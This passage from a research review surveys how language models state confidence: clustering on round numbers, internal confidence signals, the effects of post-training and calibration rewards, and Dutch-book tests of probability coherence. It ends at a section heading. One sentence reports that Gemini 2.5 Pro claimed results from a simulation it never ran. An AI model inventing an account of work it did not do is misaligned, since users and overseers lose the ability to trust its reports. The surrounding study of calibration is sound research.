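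The advantage of the 0–20 scale needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. The evidence for clustering is stronger, because other researchers have found it too. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes one test in which Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

### Do these numbers come from the corpus?

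Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often numbers occur in pretraining text. Ulmer and colleagues argue more broadly that biases in training data make models' stated confidence poorly calibrated. The explanation fits the peaks that Zhou and colleagues found at 95% and 100% in the Pile. It also fits the odd scales, where a model might choose 70 despite the instructions because it has seen 70 often and 66 rarely.

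But Dai and Wang didn't count numbers in any corpus. Their closest evidence is that two models gave multiples of five a high probability just before stating a number, and that this probability rose and fell with how often the models chose such numbers. That correlation was almost bound to appear, because the models in the main experiment always wrote their most likely token. The evidence shows that the preference exists before the model writes the number, but not where it came from.

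The result on the 0–20 scale is ambiguous for a similar reason. Multiples of five were much less common there, which Dai and Wang attribute to the scale having fewer familiar round numbers. But a model that still favored 90% and 95% and converted them correctly would produce the same drop, because they become 18 and 19.

Frequency alone also doesn't explain why 50 wasn't the most common answer from any of the six models, since the Pile has a large peak at 50% as well. Their answers must depend at least partly on the request, and perhaps on how often the models tend to be right.

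*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists number frequency, rounding conventions and the way a model splits numerals into tokens as other possible influences. A person who says "90%" rather than "91%" signals that the figure is approximate, and a model could learn this convention from text without being misled by it. Rewards in post-training could also favor high numbers.

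### Confidence compared with random numbers

A study of random numbers makes simple frequency an even less convincing explanation. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked open models for a random integer between 1 and some maximum. Ansari summed the probability that a model gave to the usual ways of writing each number, rather than collecting samples, then compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

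In all 15 usable pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's choices were less evenly spread. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B spread its probability fairly evenly, while the tuned version put almost all of it on 17.

The next table covers requests for a number from 1 to 100. A value of 1 means the models chose these numbers as often as a fair draw would. The multiples of 10 exclude 100.

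| Numbers | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

When asked for random numbers, base models treated round numbers much like any others, and tuned models avoided them. Dai and Wang's models, which were also post-trained, favored round numbers when stating their confidence. Models seem to have learned different habits for different requests, perhaps because people think 42 looks random and 90 looks like a level of confidence. If 90 and 100 were simply easy for a model to produce, they should turn up in both tasks.

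The comparison also shows that post-training can create number habits that the base model lacked. Ansari suggests that the tuned models may have learned human habits from their post-training data, but couldn't test this because that data isn't public. A model's stated confidence might therefore be shaped by a modest number of example dialogues rather than by web text.

Two differences limit this comparison. Ansari's models had at most 8 billion parameters, whereas most of those in the confidence study were much larger, and the base models needed a different prompt, with two worked examples. Using Ansari's method to measure stated confidence in the same pairs of models would be a much better test of whether the tendency to output 95 begins in pretraining.

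### Is confidence computed before anyone asks for it?

A model that only imitated the confidence language in its training text would not need an internal estimate of whether its answer is right. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such an estimate in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The model answered each question and then rated its confidence using one of ten phrases.

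A model of this kind processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The researchers concentrated on the line break right after the answer, which comes before the request for a confidence rating, and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to state its confidence. If the activation at the line break contains information about confidence, the model must have computed it before reaching the request.

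In a steering experiment, the researchers found the direction in which activations differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then shifted the activations along it. Shifting them at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Shifting them at the colon also changed it, but in later layers (30 to 35). Shifting them at the token just after the line break had no effect.

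**Patching.** They next replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which hid the answer from the model. Its stated confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring only the line break's original activation brought back part of the confidence, although the answer was still hidden.

The activation at the line break might represent the content of the answer rather than confidence in it, so the researchers moved that activation from one question to another. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the model's stated confidence on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised stated confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

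Finally, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, in a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers.

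These results suggest that the model gathers information about confidence from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when asked. Kumaran and colleagues consider this the main route but not the only one. With a longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break had no effect, possibly because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between. They found similar patterns in a smaller Qwen model and, with some exceptions, in a model that reasons before answering.

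This is good evidence against pure imitation. If the model simply produced whatever number usually follows a request for confidence, moving an activation that came before the request shouldn't change the number in a consistent direction.

### What the internal signal measures

The same study found that the stored signal is more than a summary of token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on the answer's token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

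Any extra information in stated confidence did not make it better than average token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones in this test. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability.

In the later study, Kumaran examined what the extra information might be. Models answered questions and rated their confidence, then saw each answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know." If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict this decision only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

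Stated confidence predicted whether the model would give or withhold an answer considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of models, question sets and prompts, its AUROC was 0.16 higher on average for the decision. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. A gap could arise without any extra information if the model withheld every answer whose confidence fell below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, using four models that answered without reasoning first. For confidence stated in words, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49.

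Activations recorded just after the answer are consistent with this interpretation. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier could use them to predict whether the model would later stand by its answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was about 0.66.

This evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects an internal signal specific to each answer, but that signal is closer to a readiness to commit to the answer than to knowledge of whether it is true. A model could have learned that readiness from how people defend certain kinds of claims, or from rewards in post-training, so the signal may still depend on the training text.

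The result is less clear for models that reason before answering. They showed a similar gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness, but stated confidence was better than token probabilities at identifying right answers in four of seven comparisons. Token probabilities are a poor measure of these models' uncertainty, because much of it lies in the reasoning rather than in the final token.

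### Where overconfidence arises in the network

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two instruction-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They then measured how strongly the model favored high numbers such as 85 and 90 over low ones such as 15 and 20.

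The main analysis used cases where the model was much less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong answer. This difference in confidence came mostly from a small group of components in the middle and later layers. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for two other sets. Removing fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components eliminated about three-quarters of the preference for high numbers.

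Adjusting the ten components while the model stated its confidence greatly reduced the calibration error. On one set of questions, the ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. As the first section explained, a model can get a very low ECE by giving every answer roughly the same confidence, and these results show signs of this. The adjustment that gave Llama its lowest ECE, 0.018, had a Brier score of 0.161. A weaker adjustment had a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146, so it probably kept more of the useful differences in confidence between answers.

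According to Zhao and colleagues, these components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct, and may add confidence by default. This would help explain why models so often output confidence scores of 95 or 100. But locating the components doesn't show how training produced them, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may have contributed.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in numbers in Qwen3-4B. It used short puzzles, such as one in which a pencil is in one of three boxes. If the text rules out two boxes, the pencil is certainly in the third, but if it rules out only one, the model should express uncertainty.

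The researchers collected the model's answers in three forms: an ordinary sentence, an answer with the option of saying "I don't know", and a confidence score from 1 to 5. They then identified 20 internal features that made the model more likely to write words such as "might", and tripled their strength on the puzzles where it had been wrongly certain.

| Form of answer | Wrongly certain on uncertain puzzles | Errors corrected by strengthening the features |
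|---|---|---|
| Sentence with "is" or "might" | 14% | about 94% |
| Option to say "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The same features that changed "is" to "might" also made the model more likely to answer "I don't know", so they seem to represent uncertainty fairly generally. But they barely affected the scores. In the cases where the model was wrongly certain, it gave a score of 5 an average probability of 95%, and strengthening the features wasn't enough to change this.

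The numerical test has a flaw that may account for some of the 80%. Its prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, without first asking it to answer. A model certain that the puzzle had no definite answer could reasonably say 5. Mazzaccara and colleagues also chose the features for their effect on words, so the features were more likely to change words than numbers. They tested one small model with its reasoning turned off, and larger models may behave differently.

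### Separating the signal from the number

These findings are compatible if a model states its confidence in two steps, first forming an internal signal about its answer and then translating that signal into a word or number. The signal can be informative even if the translation is poor, and patterns learned from text could shape the translation without destroying the signal.

Some direct evidence supports treating the two separately. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. But when the researchers kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words, stated confidence shifted by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. A system that accepted only answers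 with at least 80% confidence would have changed its decision on 4% to 9% of them. The AUROCs are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight mistakes, but the shifts are hard to explain if stated confidence simply reflects a fixed signal.

A model also has to translate its confidence signal into words if it states its confidence verbally. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models a scale on which "likely" means 60% to 70% and "unlikely" means 30% to 40%. In the surveys described earlier, people took "likely" to mean about 70–75% and "unlikely" to mean about 20%. A model whose signal corresponded to 75% would have to choose "very good chance" on this scale, although most people would call 75% "likely".

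The effect on calibration depends on what kind of error the model makes when it translates its internal signal into stated confidence. Suppose the signal sorts the model's answers into three equally large groups, of which 60%, 80% and 97% are correct. The table gives the ECE for three ways of reporting the signal, with each stated value treated as its own bin.

| What the model says for the three groups | ECE | Do the numbers distinguish the groups? |
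|---|---|---|
| 85%, 90% and 95% | 12 points | Yes |
| 95% for all three | 16 points | No |
| A random number from 0 to 100 | 34 points | No |

The pattern in the top row is easy to correct, because anyone who knows the model's record can read 85% as 60% and 90% as 80%. If the model gives 95% confidence for everything, a correction can lower the figure to the average accuracy of 79%, but it can't recover the differences between groups. It can't recover them from random confidence figures either. In both cases, the model might still contain information about these differences that a probe could detect but users couldn't.

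Incoherent pages could plausibly contribute to any of these patterns. Templates that repeat one high figure might strengthen a default such as 95%. Arbitrary percentages might also weaken the link between the signal and the number. The strong clustering in Dai and Wang's results looks much more like a default than like random reporting. This is evidence against random percentages being the main influence on how these models turn the signal into a number, though a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

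Bad text may also damage the signal itself. Kumaran and colleagues show that a signal exists in finished models, but not that it would be equally good regardless of the training text. None of these interpretability studies compares models trained on different pretraining text or follows stated confidence from a base model through post-training. So they can't show whether the tendency to output 95 came from the web or from the examples and rewards used to turn the model into an assistant.

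## Does later training erase what pretraining taught about expressing uncertainty?

When people ask a model how sure it is, they are usually using a post-trained model. If junk pages distort a base model's confidence but post-training replaces what the base model learned, users will never see the effect. The cleanest test of what pretraining contributes is to ask the base and post-trained versions of one model the same questions, and a few studies have done so.

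### What each stage trains

Instruction tuning continues training with log loss, this time on example dialogues, so a model learns to express whatever confidence the examples express.

In preference training, people choose the better of two responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the main model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged responses lower scores, the main model will hedge less, even though nobody set out to change its confidence.

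Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only a correct final answer. A model gets the same reward for an answer whether it reports 60% or 100% confidence, so training can shift its stated confidence with nothing in the reward to correct it.

### The same model before and after

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA, and after each answer gave the probability that it was right. Each table cell gives the base version's figure and then the tuned version's.

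| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ARC-Easy | 81% → 82% | 50% → 60% | 0.35 → 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 72% → 72% | 60% → 69% | 0.41 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5, CommonsenseQA | 85% → 83% | 27% → 39% | 0.59 → 0.47 |
| Mistral, ARC-Easy | 80% → 83% | 77% → 94% | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 60% → 60% | 85% → 92% | 0.37 → 0.35 |
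| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 57% → 69% | 48% → 92% | 0.25 → 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1, ARC-Easy | 82% → 82% | 49% → 90% | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU | 64% → 68% | 48% → 92% | 0.17 → 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 71% → 76% | 47% → 91% | 0.24 → 0.16 |

Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, usually by much more than accuracy, but the ECE fell in six of them, mainly because most of the base models had been underconfident. Llama's stated confidence on ARC-Easy rose from 49% to 90%, which brought it closer to the model's accuracy of 82%. Almost the same rise on MMLU left its confidence well above its accuracy of 68%.

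*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a different result. Stated percentages were worse calibrated after post-training in all six pairs of open models it compared on MMLU. The scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. Each model gave its confidence in all four options of each question, three of which are always wrong. A model that always said 25% would have an ECE of zero, so a general rise above that level makes the score worse. For the smaller Gemma 3 model, the ECE rose from 0.46 to 0.71, close to the 0.75 that complete confidence in every option would produce.

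Both results fit the idea that post-training raises stated confidence largely regardless of the question. Whether this helps depends on how much confidence the base model expressed and which answers the model has to judge.

The same study tried to separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. It concludes that tuning is the main cause of the miscalibration. For stated percentages, however, the chat format raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B more than tuning did. The ECE was 0.17 in the base version, 0.21 in the tuned version without the chat format and 0.41 with it. Models were also, on average, 18 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Ordinary web pages have no assistant's turn, so this part of the overconfidence probably comes from post-training.

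### How good is a base model's stated confidence?

The base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated. On MMLU, base Qwen2.5's were worse than random, with an ECE of 0.41. Percentages drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 100 would have an ECE of about 0.30 at the model's 72% accuracy.

Base Qwen2.5's calibration also varied a lot from one test to another. The model was extremely underconfident on CommonsenseQA, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found it badly overconfident on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

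A base model's stated confidence is an unreliable baseline because base models aren't trained to follow requests. A strange number may mean only that the model continued the prompt as some other kind of text. A researcher who found that junk pages changed the number would have to show that the change held across several prompts. Otherwise, the change might reflect only a different prediction about what kind of document the prompt belonged to.

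### Preference training and the penalty for hedging

The change is clearer in models' words than in their numbers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models at different stages of training. The base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and so did the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. After preference training, the models used more expressions of certainty than hedges. The base models' pattern resembles that of Stack Exchange answers, where hedges were about four times as common as boosters in the counts described earlier. Preference training may therefore have reversed a habit learned from web text.

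To find out why, the researchers had a public reward model score different ways of answering questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The people whose choices had trained the reward model showed a much milder bias. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the responses they rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so these people apparently slightly disliked hedging but did not favor certainty. Capital cities are a narrow test, because a hedge is seldom useful when the answer is easy to look up.

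*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same problem in other reward models. Every model it tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A correction based on the models' internal activations reduced the bias.

Preference training also affects token probabilities, which makes an early result harder to interpret. According to *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction-tuned models' stated probabilities were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Many researchers took this as a reason to ask models for their confidence directly.

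Newer comparisons by Proskurina and colleagues don't reproduce the result. In the nine tuned cases, stated confidence was never better calibrated than token probabilities, and it tied once. Tuning narrowed the gap in eight cases, partly because it made token probabilities less well calibrated in all nine. Stated confidence can therefore look better after post-training simply because token probabilities have become worse.

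### Teaching a model to state probabilities

Post-training can also target confidence directly. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage. They measured how often it correctly answered each type of addition or subtraction problem, then used that percentage as the label for every problem of that type. If GPT-3 solved 30% of a certain kind of subtraction problem, they trained it to say 30% for all problems of that kind, even those it answered correctly.

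They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, but giving the model 50 examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning, worked almost as well. It seems unlikely that 50 examples could teach a model to judge its own arithmetic from nothing, so pretraining had probably already given GPT-3 a usable signal. The percentages that the fine-tuned model stated, however, seem to have come from the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspected that it would state a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure had appeared in its fine-tuning data.

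Chaudhry and colleagues ran a similar experiment on base and tuned versions of Google's Gemini 1.0. They asked each model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. The base versions were better calibrated by this measure. The researchers then corrected the remaining errors in these probabilities with a small set of labeled questions and converted the probabilities to phrases, using a survey of what people mean by them. They fine-tuned each model to add the right phrase to its answers. Afterward, both the base and the tuned versions used the phrases in a well-calibrated way on two sets of factual questions. Targeted training apparently mattered more than which version they started with.

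### A preregistered failure

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a low-compute version of this idea on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli preregistered the method and the rule for judging success. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The training examples stated 5% confidence for questions with no correct answers, 95% for those with ten, and intermediate values for the rest. Cacioli describes this as learning from self-consistency, but the confidence labels also depend on an answer key because they are based on the number of correct answers.

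The training set included only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. That left 1,107 examples, nearly all with very high confidence. The training failed by the registered rule. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, barely better than guessing, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The share of answers given with near-maximum confidence rose from 97.7% to 98.4%. Almost none of the training examples expressed doubt, so the training did not teach the model when to express it.

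Cacioli then ran an unplanned experiment with all 2,000 examples. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, while a control model trained on the same examples with shuffled confidence labels stayed at 0.501. But the model used almost only two levels of confidence. It gave 5% confidence to about half of its answers, and 22% of those were right. It gave 95% to nearly all the rest, and 77% of those were right. Accuracy again fell by more than seven points, so training had changed the answers as well as the confidence.

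Training on 2,000 examples was enough to move the model well away from its default of near-certainty, so what pretraining and the original post-training had taught it about stating numbers wasn't hard to change. However, this was one training run on one small model, and the positive result needs a preregistered repeat.

The failed version also shows how a data filter that seems to improve quality can remove the examples a model needs to learn when to be unsure. The same could happen in pretraining if a filter discards hesitant text along with nonsense.

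### Rewards that score calibration

Damani and colleagues added a calibration term to the usual reward for a correct answer. The model states a confidence *q* with each answer and loses that answer's Brier score, the squared difference between *q* and the outcome. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which gives it an expected reward of *p*². That reward is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and admitting it.

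Some other calibration scores would give a model a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose. With log loss instead of the squared difference, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary paragraphs missing. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets.

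| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other questions | AUROC on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more answers right. Its ECE of 0.37 is exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would get by always stating 100% confidence. The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but left an ECE of 0.21 on other questions. Training for calibration carried over to new subjects, though far from completely.

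### Why a few high numbers persist

Habits from earlier training limit what calibration rewards can change. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three off-the-shelf reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than one answer in 20, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs that a model produces, so it would have few low-confidence answers to reward in these models.

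The researchers express this with a formula. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value *i*, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and *J* the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to the model's underlying score for that value, $\eta_i$, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 of 100 samples and 40% in the other. Stating 40% earns a better reward, but the gradient toward it is only 0.003. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be about 25 times larger.

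In one training run with the reward designed by Damani and colleagues, the expected calibration error fell, but the model still used only a few confidence values. When the model moved from one set of math problems to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39% and its average confidence by less than 10%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that, even after explicit calibration training, stated confidence collapsed to the same few values for right and wrong answers. It argues that no redesign of the reward can fix this as long as the model has to write its confidence as text. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the confidence in text but also uses confidence statements the model makes while reasoning.

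Wang and colleagues instead briefly fine-tuned the model on its own answers before reinforcement learning, with confidence labels spread across the scale. This lowered the ECE measured after reinforcement learning from 0.14 to 0.09 on math and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. The habit was therefore persistent, but training could change it. Because their models had already been through post-training, the experiment shows that a habit can carry over from one later stage to another, but not that this habit began in pretraining.

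Recent open models differ widely in how useful their stated confidence is. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked three of them how likely they were to answer a question correctly and compared the result with their success rate over 100 attempts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did better than random percentages on all seven question sets, but Qwen3-8B did so on only four. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's squared error was 0.47, compared with 0.31 for random percentages. These models had different pretraining text as well as different post-training, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. Developers haven't released base versions of the strongest commercial models, so researchers can't compare the models that interest users most before and after post-training.

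### Does post-training overwrite old habits or reuse them?

On one interpretation, post-training outweighs anything that junk pages contributed. Llama's average confidence rose by more than 40 points after tuning, and it's hard to believe that a small share of incoherent pages could have an effect that large. Results from Cacioli and from Chaudhry and colleagues show that modest fine-tuning can change how a model states its confidence.

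The other interpretation is that post-training adjusts confidence habits the model already has. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence. They found the direction in a base model's activations that separates high from low stated confidence, then shifted the tuned version's activations along it. Depending on the strength of the shift, tuned Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence ranged from 11% to 96%, compared with 88% without the shift. The same method worked in Qwen2.5 and Mistral, so part of the mechanism that controls stated confidence survives tuning. But the experiment doesn't show what set the normal level of 88%, which could well have been post-training.

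Miao and Ungar also found that, in base Qwen2.5, the direction that predicts stated confidence is almost unrelated to the one that predicts accuracy. If so, the link between what a model knows and the confidence it states is already weak before post-training begins. Incoherent probability language in web text might be the cause, but it might also be that web pages contain no questions to the model about its own answers.

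The two interpretations may each be true for different kinds of questions. Post-training data contains a lot of math, science and factual questions, and probably few requests for match forecasts or local snow probabilities. Yet the theory of next-word prediction suggests that junk pages do the most damage on those forecasting prompts. The calibration reward in the HotpotQA experiment worked much less well on other kinds of questions, so post-training might correct a model's confidence on the usual benchmarks but barely change it on forecasts.

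An experiment could separate these possibilities by teaching a model a harmless habit. Researchers would continue pretraining one copy of a base model on pages where "83%" appears unusually often, and another copy on the same pages with ordinary percentages. After confirming that the first copy states 83% more often than the second, they would give both the same post-training and ask for their confidence on trivia questions and forecasts.

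| Result after post-training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The copies no longer differ on either kind of question | Post-training overwrote the habit |
| The first copy still prefers 83% on both | Post-training reused the habit |
| The first copy prefers 83% only on forecasts | Post-training changed the habit only where its data reached |

The researchers would need to repeat the post-training with different random seeds, because even two runs from the same base model will differ in confidence. They should also vary when the model sees the planted pages. A habit learned in the last days of pretraining could be stronger, or easier to remove, than one learned from pages scattered through the whole corpus.

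The opposite experiment would apply several kinds of post-training to one base model. If the resulting models differed in stated confidence as much as unrelated models do, post-training would be the main influence. Web text could still have a smaller effect, but detecting it would require comparing models pretrained on different text.

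## Do models give incoherent probabilities, and could web text be the cause?

Language models, even recent ones, often give incoherent probabilities. We would expect this if they learned from incoherent web text. But small models trained only on consistent texts also give incoherent probabilities, so incoherent answers alone don't show that web text is the cause.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, like the two tickets in the first section that cost £1.30 together and paid £1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a similar example, in which someone assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two events, exactly one of which will happen. If they buy a ticket on each event for 60p and 50p, and the winning ticket pays £1, they lose 10p. If their probabilities added up to 0.9 instead, they would lose 10p by selling both tickets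 at the corresponding prices.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. Researchers can therefore test coherence on events that haven't happened yet.

Incoherence also reduces accuracy. Changing the probabilities of A and B from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if A happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if B happens. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) points out that any incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth.

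### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for the most profitable Dutch book against each model's forecasts. They showed the model a stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns, measured in standard deviations, into four ranges and asked about all 14 events these ranges can form, such as "below −1" or "between −1 and 1". They asked each question in a separate session and repeated the exercise for 100 combinations of stock and date.

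A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under linear limits, then found the largest guaranteed profit:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event *i*, and $b_i$ is the number of £1 tickets bought on that event, with negative values for tickets sold. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event *i* happens under outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The program finds the bets with the highest worst-case return.

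In one case, a model gave a 40.00% probability to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two narrow ranges add up to 78.33%, not 81.67%. If £1 tickets are priced at the model's probabilities, buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of one on the wide range guarantees a profit of 1.1p. This figure also measures how incoherent the forecasts are, because raising the two narrow forecasts and lowering the wide one by 1.1 percentage points each would make them agree.

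The average profit was £0.0021 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of 15 models, and £0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Rounding could account for at most £0.00005. A model that answered 50% to all 14 questions would lose £0.25, so Mistral's forecasts were only slightly more coherent. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models were generally more accurate.

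Adding questions about two stocks at once raised GPT-OSS-120B's average loss by £0.0024. Extra questions can never lower this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets that contained all the parts of some total still had larger losses, by about £0.001 for two stocks and £0.002 for two days. But coherent answers to these sets must satisfy one more equation, so equally large errors would produce more incoherence. The result therefore doesn't show that models make bigger errors on linked questions.

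Irrelevant details had a larger effect, in some cases increasing the loss about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence. The largest increases came from a note giving the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and from one saying the user felt optimistic.

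### Separate chats and single chats

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 sets of questions about politics, business and other news. The table shows some of the contradictions in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers when each question had its own chat.

| Rule | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite total 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
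| A narrower event can't be more likely | Nvidia's stock closes below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | It closes below $140: 90% |
| Rewording doesn't change a probability | At least 1,000 people die in conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats, the models broke each rule in more than half of the cases, with few exceptions. The researchers counted any gap as a violation, however small. When they asked the questions in a single chat, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30.

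Andrews and Sarkar found much the same with GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events at once nearly eliminated its incoherence, and asking about an event together with its opposite reduced it. Separate questioning therefore explains much of the incoherence, but it can't explain all of it, because a model with one settled probability for each event would give consistent answers in any chat. Coherence within a chat is also easy to achieve, since a model that has just answered 35% can subtract that from 100% and answer 65% for the opposite event, whether or not 35% was a sensible forecast.

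Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models revise probabilities correctly given new evidence. In one task with fictional proteins, the correct probabilities after a measurement were 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma gave 64.3% and 35.7% when it had to answer immediately, but exactly the right figures when it could reason first. A harder version required a simulation. Without code, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from a simulation it had never run, and gave 84.7% to a protein whose correct probability was about 26%. When it could run code, it gave 26.6%. These models evidently learned the rules of probability despite any damage from training text, although they often fail to apply them in a quick answer.

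### A pull toward 50%

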